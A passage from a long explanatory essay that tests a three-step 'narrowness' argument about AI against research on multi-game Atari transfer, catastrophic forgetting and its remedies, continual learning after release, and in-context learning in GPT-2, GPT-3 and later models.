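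Parisotto and colleagues also tested transfer directly. They trained a larger student on 13 games, then used its weights as the starting point for learning seven others. After 3 million frames of Breakout, the pretrained network scored 216, compared with 29 for one that started from random weights. By 10 million frames the scores were 311 and 259, so pretraining mostly saved time. The 13 earlier games included Pong, which also requires a player to hit a moving ball with a paddle. On Robotank, a first-person tank game unlike any of the 13, pretraining lowered the score after 10 million frames to 23, compared with 34 from random weights.

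Imitation still required a trained expert for every game. To do without the experts, researchers had to deal with differences in scoring. A network that estimates future points changes each weight w in proportion to its error:

change in w ∝ (G − v) · ∂v/∂w

where v is the estimate and G is the total reward that actually followed, with later rewards counting for less. If one game pays a thousand times as many points as another, its errors, and so its changes to the shared weights, can be about a thousand times as large. Training then serves the high-scoring game and largely ignores the other.

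DQN's designers had limited the problem by clipping rewards, treating any above 1 as 1 and any below −1 as −1. But an agent trained this way learns to score often rather than highly. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) pointed out that this can change how the agent plays, and according to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), clipping makes games such as Bowling impossible to solve. Clipping also doesn't fully balance the games, because a game that gives rewards often still produces larger totals than one that gives them rarely.

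In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) extended PopArt, a rescaling method introduced in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, to many games at once. Their version keeps a running average μ and a typical spread σ of the totals in each game, and trains the network to predict (G − μ)/σ instead of the total G. Suppose totals average 2,500 with a spread of 500 in one game, and 12 with a spread of 4 in another. A total of 3,000 in the first game and 16 in the second both become 1, so they carry equal weight in training.

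As the agent improves, μ and σ change, which would distort everything the network had already learned to predict. PopArt therefore adjusts the last layer's weights w and constant b at the same moment:

w′ = (σ/σ′) · w  and  b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

where the marks denote new values. Converted back into points, the network's predictions stay exactly as they were.

Hessel and colleagues trained one agent on 57 Atari games at once. It chose its moves with the same weights in every game and was not told which game it was playing. The agent used PopArt, a method that adjusts for differences in reward scale between games. Its median score was 111% of human level, compared with 60% for the same kind of agent without PopArt. Without reward clipping, the PopArt agent still reached 107%, while the other fell to 0.3%, having learned almost nothing on at least half the games. This suggests that the games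 could share a network and that the obstacle was largely their different reward scales. But Hessel and colleagues did not test the agent on any game outside the 57, so its scores are not evidence of transfer to new games.

### How far step 2 was true in 2016

Step 2 was accurate if "skill" means the finished ability of a trained system. Etzioni was right that success at Go did not make a system even ordinarily competent at other tasks, and game-playing agents could fail at slightly altered versions of the games they were trained on.

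If step 2 covers everything a network has learned, it was already false. Razavian and colleagues published their results two and a half years before the White House report, and Actor-Mimic gave a network a head start on Breakout almost a year before the report. Neither came close to the transfer that the White House's experts were waiting for, such as translation practice that helps with writing poetry. In these results, skills transferred only between photograph tasks or between Atari games, usually with new training for each task, and the benefit shrank or reversed as the tasks grew less alike.

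Step 2 therefore describes the decade's best-known systems reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to what learning methods could do. Researchers usually trained and tested a game-playing agent on the same fixed game, so training did little to encourage skills that would carry over to other tasks.

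## Catastrophic forgetting and the accumulation of skills

Step 3 of the narrowness argument is that a neural network cannot add skills one at a time, because training on a new task destroys what it learned on the old one. This effect is called catastrophic forgetting. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, long before AlphaGo, under the name catastrophic interference. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues wrote that deep learning had brought large gains in many areas but little progress in continual learning, which means learning tasks in sequence without forgetting the earlier ones. They called the lack of algorithms for it "a key barrier to the development of artificial general intelligence". Most of them, including Hassabis, worked at DeepMind, so researchers at the company that built AlphaGo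 agreed with the sceptics on this point.

### How a new task overwrites an old one

If all the training examples come from task B, the error that each step reduces doesn't measure performance on task A. Both tasks use the same weights, so a step that improves performance on B can ruin it on A.

A network with only two weights, θ1 and θ2, is enough to show this. Let the errors on the two tasks be

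L_A = ½[100(θ1 − 1)² + (θ2 − 1)²]

L_B = ½(θ1 + θ2 − 4)²

Training on A ends at (1, 1), the only point where L_A is zero. L_A is a hundred times more sensitive to θ1 than to θ2. Any two weights that add up to 4 solve task B perfectly.

Training on B then starts from (1, 1). L_B depends only on the sum of the weights, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount and stops at (2, 2). L_B has fallen from 2 to 0, but L_A has risen from 0 to 50.5, and the change in θ1 accounts for 50 of that. The point (1, 3) would also have solved B, with L_A at only 2. Plain training misses it because L_B is the same at (1, 3) and (2, 2).

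### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed adding a penalty to the new task's error, a method they called elastic weight consolidation:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,i)²

Here θ*_A,i is the value of weight i at the end of training on A. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back towards its old value. Fᵢ sets the spring's stiffness by estimating how sharply the error on A would rise if that weight moved, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. The Fᵢ come from the Fisher information, which can be calculated from ordinary gradients, so the method needs little computation even for large networks.

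Near the bottom of a valley in the error, the Fisher information equals the second derivative, so in the example F is 100 for θ1 and 1 for θ2. With λ = 0.1, the total error is lowest where

(θ1 + θ2 − 4) + 10(θ1 − 1) = 0

(θ1 + θ2 − 4) + 0.1(θ2 − 1) = 0

The solution is θ1 ≈ 1.018 and θ2 ≈ 2.802. L_A is then about 1.64 instead of 50.5, and L_B is about 0.016, so the network has almost solved B while losing little performance on A. Nearly all the change is in θ2, which has little effect on L_A.

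The springs need unequal stiffness. With equally stiff springs, both weights would have to stop at about 1.18 to keep L_A at 1.64, and L_B would still be 1.34, two-thirds of its starting value. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real network. They made a series of tasks from pictures of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. Plain training on a new task erased the network's skill at the earlier ones. Equal springs protected the first task fairly well but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With the unequal springs of elastic weight consolidation, the network learned the whole series with only a modest rise in errors.

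The next experiments each used ten Atari games, picked at random from 19 that DQN could play at human level. The agent switched between them in random order, sometimes returning to an earlier game. Each game was scored from 0 for random play to a maximum of 1 for human-level play, so the highest possible total was 10. With plain training the total stayed below 1, because the agent never could play more than one game well at a time. With elastic weight consolidation it learned several games and retained the ability to play them.

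The agent still scored lower than ten separate DQNs would have. It also benefited from about four times as many weights as the standard DQN, a few weights reserved for each game, a separate store of recent play for each game, and a module that inferred which game was on the screen. The estimates of F were also imperfect. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise only in directions that F marked as irrelevant to a game, the agent's score fell, so some of the weights that the method treated as unimportant did matter.

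### Training on everything at once

If λ is 1 in the two-weight example, the penalty equals L_A, so the network minimises L_A + L_B, as it would if one training run mixed examples of both tasks. In a real network the penalty only roughly approximates L_A, whereas training on examples of task A uses the actual error. Kirkpatrick and colleagues accepted that networks do not forget when training interleaves data from all the tasks, and cited the multi-game Atari networks of Rusu and Parisotto as proof. But they objected that an agent learning its tasks one at a time would have to store and replay data from each, and the amount stored would grow with the number of tasks.

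Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then used for many tasks, avoid catastrophic forgetting because their developers collect the data in advance and shuffle it. Examples of translation, programming and other tasks therefore appear throughout training.

Adding a skill to a trained model is harder than including it from the start. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on continual learning, claims that developers have to retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material. This is an exaggeration, because developers routinely train language models in stages, first on broad text, then on following instructions, and often on long chains of reasoning after that. If full retraining were always necessary, each stage would wipe out what the model learned in the one before.

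Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured how much these later stages erase. They compared almost 30 trained models with their own earlier versions on 12 public tests. An average score can hide forgetting, because a model that loses one American president and gains another still gets the same mark. They therefore counted the individual questions that a model answered correctly before a stage and wrongly after it, and subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. On a test with k options per question, that share is

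(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − a′)

where a and a′ are the accuracies before and after. A model that falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions would show about 2% of such losses by luck alone.

Forgetting was mostly low to moderate and tended to be lower in larger models. It was worst for questions about culture and general knowledge. Training on instructions or reasoning brought clear gains in mathematics. Some apparent losses occurred because answers were hard to extract, not because the model had lost knowledge. For example, a model specialised in programming might answer a question about who was president of the United States and then continue with lines of code.

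### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else has written. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods by training a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a simulated robot on picking up a can. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings to compare those that had learned the new task equally well. With reinforcement learning, scores on unrelated older tests barely changed. Supervised models with similar scores on the new task lost older abilities, most severely in mathematics.

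Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far training moves the model's answers. Suppose a model answers a question in one correct way 60% of the time, in another correct way 10% of the time, and wrongly the remaining 30%. Reinforcement learning can simply remove the wrong answers, which leaves the two correct ones at about 86% and 14%. But if a supervised dataset always uses the second answer, the model has to move from 10% to 100% on something it rarely said. A standard measure of the distance between old probabilities p and new ones q, the KL divergence, is

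Σ q · ln(q/p)

It is 0.36 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. Both models are now always right, but the second has changed far more.

To test whether this distance governs forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, accepting any digit of the same parity as a correct answer. They then measured how much the network had forgotten about recognising clothes, which it had learned earlier. The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting with the old model first in the formula, and 93% with the new model first. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%, even when weighted by the Fisher information that elastic weight consolidation uses. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

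They also worked out which correct labels lay closest to the network's original answers and used them for supervised training. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, so the advantage comes from staying close to the old answers, which reinforcement learning is one way to do. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) confirmed the main result in two families of language models with up to 8 billion weights. They also found that a model forgets much less during supervised training if it writes fresh practice answers at the start of each pass through the data, though writing them only once, before training, was not enough.

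The explanation is not settled. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained by reinforcement kept more of its old skills than a supervised one, even though its KL divergence was larger. It also kept more of the internal components the original model relied on, about 68% against 52%. But they studied a single model with 3 billion weights, and they measured the divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' rule concerns the new one. Harmon and colleagues' finding is a more serious complication, because they saw similar forgetting from both kinds of training among publicly available reasoning models. Those models differ in many other ways, so this does not refute the controlled comparisons, but in practice the choice of method may matter less than the experiments suggest.

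### Robot models that learned tasks in sequence

In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) tested step 3 almost exactly as stated. They trained vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements, on one simulated task after another, with no access to earlier tasks and no protection against forgetting. Across three sets of tasks, success on earlier tasks fell by less than 2% on average, and in one set it rose slightly. The results changed little when they varied the task order, lighting or camera position, or lengthened the sequence to 30 tasks.

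On the set of tasks that tests spatial relations, Hu and colleagues' model finished with an average success rate of 81.2% without elastic weight consolidation and 66.1% with it. The model forgot almost nothing without the method, and adding it made new tasks harder to learn. A model trained on all the tasks together reached 85.8%, and giving the unprotected model extra practice on its weakest tasks closed most of that gap.

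Three ingredients made this possible: a large pretrained model, reinforcement learning, and low-rank adaptation. The last of these, usually shortened to LoRA, freezes each original grid of weights W₀ and trains only a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

B and A are two narrow grids, so their product can change W₀ only in a limited number of ways. In the main model, with 7 billion weights, the corrections contained about 100 million adjustable numbers. Hu and colleagues removed each ingredient in turn, again on the spatial tasks:

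| Training | Forgetting | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 0.3 | 81.2% |
| Supervised training instead of reinforcement | 78.7 | 29.9% |
| All weights trained, without low-rank corrections | 40.9 | 7.3% |
| Small network of 12 million weights | 11.4 | 13.1% |

The small network's forgetting score looks mild only because the network performed so badly. Its final success rate was 53.7 points lower than before the sequence began.

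The two-weight example helps explain why size matters. If we add 98 more weights that B uses in the same way and A ignores, plain descent on B moves each weight by only 0.02, and L_A ends at about 0.02 instead of 50.5, without any penalty. For the robot models, Hu and colleagues similarly measured how strongly the training steps for a new task pushed on weights that mattered for the old ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the large model scored 0.02 and the small one 0.16.

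The low-rank corrections seem to limit forgetting by spreading the change evenly across layers. When Hu and colleagues trained all the weights, a few layers changed drastically. Corrections with sixteen times the usual width still caused only 0.6 points of forgetting, so narrowness alone doesn't explain the effect. The model still learned with the corrections. Each attempt at a task provides roughly one bit of information, success or failure, and the corrections' 100 million numbers are more than enough to absorb 50,000 attempts.

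These experiments all used simulation, with related tasks for similar robot arms, and 30 tasks is few compared with what a person learns in a job. Some tasks also remained hard. On a more varied benchmark, the final success rate was only 29.5%, though forgetting was again negligible. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) also attributes low forgetting to strong pretraining, together with replay of a small stock of old examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had feared that such a stock would become impractically large. Step 3 is now false as a general claim about neural networks, but it still describes small networks well, and large ones under the wrong kind of training.

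### Learning after release

A weaker form of the objection still holds. Developers freeze a model's weights when they release it, so conversations don't change them. As Transformer explains, when Claude seems to remember a user, it is reading text from a separate database. Unlike a new employee, who improves over months on the job, the model answers its thousandth request with the same weights as its first.

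In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called this a "huge huge problem" for general AI, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of the 2012 ImageNet network, agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought it might be easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. In October 2026, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* still described current agents as unable to improve reliably from experience over long deployments.

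Developers freeze a model's weights partly by choice. If every conversation changed the weights, hostile users could teach a model to be racist. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has also pointed out that safety tests done before release might no longer apply to a model that kept learning. So the lack of lasting learning in commercial models does not by itself show that such learning is impossible.

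Some people doubt that the weights need to change at all. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes that a model should finish each task by writing a few short notes that it will always see and longer documentation that it can look up. Suppose a model can read a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once and needs half of that for its current task. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of notes per task, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then a better model may be available to take over the notes and shorten them. The essay concedes that models have so far been poor at deciding what to write down, and that notes give a model information but don't improve its reasoning.

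Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested models on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. The models could already search the bank's policy documents, and after each attempt they could write notes with rules for later use. When Mistral Large learned only whether it had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times its level without notes. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times that level. With these corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. Each model also did better when it read the other's notes, so lessons in this form can pass to a different model without training.

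These gains are weak evidence of a skill that extends to new requests. Each model attempted the same 97 tasks four times, so after a correction it had effectively seen the answer to a question that would come up again. That is still useful in a bank where the same requests keep returning. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the note-keeping system. Notes can interfere with each other much as weights do. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a rule that a programming agent learned from one family of bugs can end up in its instructions for another.

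Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that notes are no substitute for updating the weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview, he objected that language models do not really learn from their conversations because "the weights never change". He called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", and he and his former student Khurram Javed propose a two-part cure. First, the network learns a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights hardly move when a new example arrives. In the two-weight example, if θ1 moved a hundredth as fast as θ2, training on B would solve it completely and leave L_A at 1.98. This resembles elastic weight consolidation, except that it slows weights down instead of pulling them back toward their old values.

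The second part, continual backpropagation, deals with a different problem. A network starts with random weights, and this variety gives training many possible features to build on. Long training uses up the variety, which makes the network worse at learning anything new. Continual backpropagation keeps adding units with random weights, and ordinary training determines which are useful. Javed doubts that developers could apply the combined method to an existing language model, since the step sizes have to develop along with the knowledge. They would need to train a new foundation model from scratch. The combined method is still a research plan, but Sutton hopes that he and Javed will have it working within a couple of years.

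Javed acknowledged that the programming tool Cursor is a partial exception among commercial products. It updates the weights of its code-completion model with data from many users at once. A large batch of varied examples damages old knowledge less than a single example does, but this method cannot teach the model something that only one user needs.

A more recent paper, *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, November 2026), combines notes with changes to the weights. It describes an agent that stores its experience as records and periodically trains on them. Before deleting the records for a skill, the agent tests the newly trained model without them against the original model with them. It deletes them only if the new model does nearly as well or better and also passes a minimum standard. With a language model of 8 billion weights, this method gave the best results on four of six benchmarks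 and came a close second on the other two.

ENGRAM avoids some forgetting by keeping old and new learning apart. If a new round of training fails the test for a skill, the agent keeps using the low-rank correction it previously approved for that skill. The agent starts with a list of skills, and a teacher demonstrates those it cannot yet perform. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that human-level learning would require a system to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out for itself what problem it was trying to solve. ENGRAM gathers some of its own data, but people still define the skills it should learn.

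## How one language model came to perform many tasks

Step 1 of the narrowness argument is that each successful AI system performs one task. This was true of AlphaGo and the ImageNet classifiers, which had no way to receive an instruction. Between 2018 and 2020, language researchers built networks that took the task as input along with the data, so a user could change the task by changing a sentence.

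### Putting the task in the input

A network built for one task estimates

p(output | input)

which is the probability of each possible output given the input. In a translation system, the input might be an English sentence and the output a German one. But someone else might want to know whether the same sentence is a complaint, and a network that does both jobs has to know which one the user wants. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, therefore wrote that a general system should estimate

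p(output | input, task)

Designers had often given a network separate parts for separate tasks. In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) instead specified each task in plain English. They rewrote every example in ten existing datasets as a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the question was "What is the translation from English to German?", the context was an English sentence and the answer was the German version. Other questions asked for a summary or a database query, or asked whether one sentence followed from another.

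They then trained one network on all ten datasets together, after starting with reading comprehension alone, and compared it with ten separate networks of the same design. The single network scored 34.7 at extracting kinds of fact absent from its training data, compared with 15.6 for the separate network. But it scored lower on translation (13.7 compared with 25.5) and database queries (58.7 compared with 72.6). Its total score over the ten tasks was 572, and the separate networks' total was 586.

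The single network did not mix up its tasks. In the answers that McCann and colleagues sampled, it used German words only when it was asked for German. It also worked when questions were reworded to some extent. It was trained to label film reviews "positive" or "negative", and its accuracy dropped only a little when the question offered "happy" and "angry" instead.

Each task still required a labelled dataset. Radford and colleagues pointed out that learning methods usually need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well. For a system meant to generalise to new tasks, each dataset counts as one example, so training it could take thousands of datasets, which would be impractical to build by hand.

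### Why predicting the next word trains many tasks

Radford and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, looked for the tasks in ordinary web pages. Their network, GPT-2, was a language model, which means that it reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The probability of a whole text x is the product of these predictions:

p(x) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

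where s₁ to sₙ are its tokens. Training reduces the total of −ln p over all of them.

Suppose a text consists of the words "translate to French", an English sentence and its French version. A conventional translation system trains only on its errors in the French, while a language model trains on its errors in the whole text. If the language model reaches the lowest possible error on the whole text, its error on the French must also be as low as possible, so it has learned to translate. This argument assumes perfect training. In small trials, Radford and colleagues found that a large enough model did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with direct supervision.

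Web pages contain many examples of tasks that a model can learn from without anyone labelling them. On one page in GPT-2's training data, a man who hates the word "perfume" says it sounds better in French, as "parfum". A model that gives "parfum" a probability of 1% has an error of −ln 0.01, or 4.6. A model that has learned the French word and gives it 50% has an error of only 0.7, so training adjusts the weights towards encoding the translation. Similarly, a quiz page trains the model to recall facts, and a page of worked sums trains it to do arithmetic, because after "48 plus 76 is" the only good prediction is "124".

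GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and trained on about 8 million web pages, which OpenAI found by following links that Reddit users had rated highly. It could attempt many tasks without further training, but it was bad at most of them:

- **Summaries.** Adding "TL;DR:" (too long; didn't read) to the end of a news article made GPT-2 summarise it. The summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. Without the cue the score fell by 6.4 points, so those few characters were telling the model which task to perform.
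- **Factual questions.** It answered 4.1% correctly on a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine.
- **Translation.** From French to English it scored 11.5 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. The best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5. GPT-2's result still surprised its makers, who had tried to remove all foreign-language pages and had left only about 10 megabytes of French.

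### A prompt, followed through

In 2020 OpenAI built GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used it to study in-context learning, or performing a task from instructions or examples in the input, without changing the weights. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, usually 10 to 100.

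One of their tests was to restore words whose letters had been rotated. A short few-shot prompt for it could look like this:

```
lyinevitab = inevitably
ntelepha = elephant
rdenga = garden
itchenk =
```

GPT-3 processes these lines like any other text and calculates a probability for every possible next token. On its own, the last line could continue in many ways, for example as computer code. The three lines above it make most continuations unlikely because in each, an English word follows the equals sign, formed by moving some letters from the front of the string to the back. If the model has picked up this pattern, it gives most of the probability to "kitchen" or the first piece of that word. The program adds that token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

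Now suppose the first three answers are 10, 8 and 6. The last line is the same, but the right continuation is now 7, the number of letters. The user has switched the task from unscrambling to counting without changing the model's weights.

With 100 examples, GPT-3 restored 38% of the rotated words, compared with 22% with one example and 4% with none. Its score at removing stray punctuation from inside a word rose from 8% with no examples to 67% with 100. It almost never reversed a word correctly, however many examples it had. All these tasks are awkward for GPT-3 because it receives text as tokens averaging about 0.7 of a word, not as separate letters.

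### GPT-3 against fine-tuned systems

Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 with systems that had trained further on each task, usually on thousands of labelled examples or more.

| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Everyday physics (PIQA) | 82.8 | 79.4 |
| Conversation about a text (CoQA) | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Eight language tasks combined (SuperGLUE) | 71.8 | 89.0 |
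| Search-engine questions (Natural Questions) | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| High-school English exams (RACE) | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| Questions that need counting or sums (DROP) | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| Same word, same meaning? (WiC) | 49.4 | 76.1 |

The TriviaQA result is the most impressive, because the rival system could look up documents while GPT-3 relied only on its weights. The PIQA result is less reliable. A bug had stopped OpenAI from removing all the test material from the training data, and GPT-3 scored about 3 points lower on the PIQA questions that were certainly not in the training data. On most other tests, leaving out questions that might have been in the training data made almost no difference to the score.

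Given 32 examples per task, GPT-3 scored well below the best system on SuperGLUE but beat BERT-Large, a widely used model that scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples. GPT-3 did no better than chance on WiC and was generally weak at comparing two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected this weakness was partly due to the model processing text in only one direction.

They also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3 to find out whether in-context learning followed a scaling law, improving with size as regularly as next-word prediction did. Across 42 tests, zero-shot scores rose steadily with size and few-shot scores rose faster. Examples were of little use to small models and could even lower their accuracy. When the task was to supply the last word of a passage, adding fill-in-the-blank examples cut the smallest model's accuracy from 43% to 22% but raised GPT-3's from 76% to 86%.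 The second-largest model, with 13 billion weights, added two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time, whereas GPT-3 always got them right.

### From continuing text to following instructions

GPT-3 continued text, which is not always what a user wants. When Brown and colleagues gave it the first sentence of a news article, it often produced replies or follow-up tweets, as if the sentence were a tweet. It wrote short articles reliably only when they supplied three earlier articles, followed by the headline and subtitle of the next one.

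Instruction tuning largely removed this problem. Developers fine-tune the model on many kinds of written requests paired with good responses, and usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. The model then responds to a request by carrying it out, and the user rarely needs to supply examples. McCann and colleagues had also stated tasks in words, but their network had to learn nearly everything from its ten datasets, whereas instruction tuning starts from a model that has already learned much of the necessary skill from ordinary text.

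GPT-3's successors now complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, prove open mathematical conjectures, and work with pictures as well as text.

### Is text prediction itself one narrow task?

Many people saw little new in GPT-3. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)* that it contained no major new technology and was basically a scaled-up GPT-2. But he also thought it suggested "a potential mindless path to artificial general intelligence" (quoted in *How GPT-3 Can Make Us More Human*). Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti tested it on mathematics, meaning and ethics, and called any reading of it as a step towards general intelligence "merely uninformed science fiction". The reply *Imitating Imitation* argues that their three tests had significant flaws.

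Oren Etzioni, whose science exam no program had passed in 2016, said in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (October 2020) that a language model only computes whether the next word is more likely to be "architecture", "elephant" or "the". Doing this over a huge amount of text, he said, is not reading or understanding. He compared the excitement to the 1950s, when a program first proved theorems in logic and people thought human-level intelligence was near. The psychologist Steven Pinker criticized GPT-3's narrowness more directly in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples…*, calling the model "unquestionably awesome at its designed-in goal of extrapolating text".

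GPT-3 had a single training objective, predicting text. AlphaGo was trained only to win, and it learned only Go because all its games were Go games. A text predictor has to learn whatever its text requires, which may be French in one place and subtraction in another. Translation and subtraction have different standards of success, so they ordinarily count as two tasks. Calling both "extrapolating text" does not make the ability narrow, because the phrase also covers writing a program or passing Etzioni's exam.

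Etzioni said that children can start using a word after hearing it once. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 for a similar ability by defining made-up words and asking for sentences that used them. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote that "we screeghed at each other for several minutes", which is clumsy but has a plausible past tense. The test was informal and used only a handful of words. Etzioni also doubted that anyone would rely on GPT-3 for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. GPT-3 scored 65% on analogy questions from older versions of the exam, compared with an average of 57% for applicants, though analogies were only one part of the exam.

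He also said that in machine learning, people define the problem and choose how to represent it, and the machine does only the "last mile" of finding statistical patterns. Prompting changed this only partly. A person still chose the task and OpenAI's staff still built the model, but a typed request could now replace months of collecting data and training for each new task.

Brown and colleagues themselves raised two objections to text prediction. The training objective gives every token equal weight, regardless of its importance, and a model trained only on text has no experience of acting in the world. They expected prediction alone to reach its limits and suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning and images, all of which developers have since added. These problems limit how well prediction teaches certain things, but a model can still perform hundreds of tasks despite them.

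### Do prompts teach anything new?

The other objection is that a prompt only retrieves a task the model learned in training. Brown and colleagues accepted that this was partly true. GPT-3 can't have learned French from the 64 pairs of sentences in a translation prompt. But they thought it was especially likely to have learned to unscramble words from the prompt. They wrote that GPT-3 might fall at different points between these two extremes depending on the task.

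The retrieval view has a simple mathematical form. If training text is a mixture of hidden tasks t, an ideal predictor works out which task the prompt belongs to:

p(output | prompt) = Σₜ p(t | examples) · p(output | input, t)

Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 against the text being a word puzzle, and each worked example is 50 times more likely to appear if the text is a word puzzle than if it isn't. After three examples, the odds are 125 to 1 in favour (50³ ÷ 1,000). The predictor can now solve the puzzle with a skill it already had, because the examples only identify which skill to use. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* that, under mild assumptions, a model trained on a mixture of tasks can efficiently pick up those tasks through prompts. They concluded that in-context learning "is more about identifying the task than about learning it".

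Even if retrieval were the whole explanation, step 1 would still be false, because a network that can retrieve hundreds of tasks can perform them. The retrieval view does raise doubt about whether the network can perform new tasks. Researchers can test this only with material that cannot have been in the training data.

*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on text in which some words had been swapped for others. In one version, a fixed code replaced each chosen word with the same unrelated word every time, so "school" might always become "apple". In the other, the replacement was random each time, which left nothing to decode. Both versions kept the same layout and unaltered words, so they would equally help a model that only recognised a familiar task. Any advantage on the fixed code must therefore come from the examples in the prompt.

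The fixed code gave a modest advantage. With 20 examples, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 classified product reviews as favourable or unfavourable with 72.3% accuracy under the fixed code and 64.7% under the random one. With 50 examples, the scores were 82.6% and 72.5%. Fang and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and dataset with 20 examples, and the fixed code gave better results in 13. The gap was no larger in a model with 70 billion weights. The models may not have decoded the reviews, since learning that "apple" tends to appear in favourable ones would also help, but they could have learned this, too, only from the prompt.

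*Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) reports in-context learning in models that predict genetic sequences, so the ability does not require training on text in which people explain tasks to each other.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks closer to ordinary work than these artificial ciphers. Experts wrote 500 documents containing information very unlikely to be in the models' training data, such as the laws of a fictional country, a new programming language or the manual for an imaginary fleet of drones, and set 1,899 tasks based on them. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Nearly all of this success must therefore come from the information in the prompt.

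The scores are still low, partly because the marking was strict. A task had about 17 criteria on average, and missing one meant failure. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. But the models also made mistakes that lenient marking would not excuse. When asked to plan an urgent drone delivery, Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use a command that did not exist, but left out the airspace request that the manual required. All ten models did worst, averaging 11.8%, when they had to work out a rule from data or reason inside a simulated environment. They were better at applying rules stated explicitly in the document.

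More capable models have since replaced all ten, so the scores no longer reflect current ability. The tasks were still difficult in July 2026, when *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* tried twelve methods on them and found only limited gains over putting the whole document in the prompt. Missing information was rarely the cause, since 95.5% of the requirements it examined could be traced to the task or the document.

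Dou and colleagues say the models applied existing reasoning skills to new knowledge, much as a lawyer who moves to another country learns new statutes without having to relearn how to reason. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can learn new facts and rules from a prompt, but weaker evidence that it can acquire a wholly new skill. How in-context learning works is also unsettled, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, calls it "poorly understood".

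## One network for text, images and control

GPT-3 could move from one task to another because its instructions, examples and answers were all text. Playing a video game or moving a robot arm also involves pictures, button presses and motor commands. Designers have to put all of these into a common format for one network to handle them.

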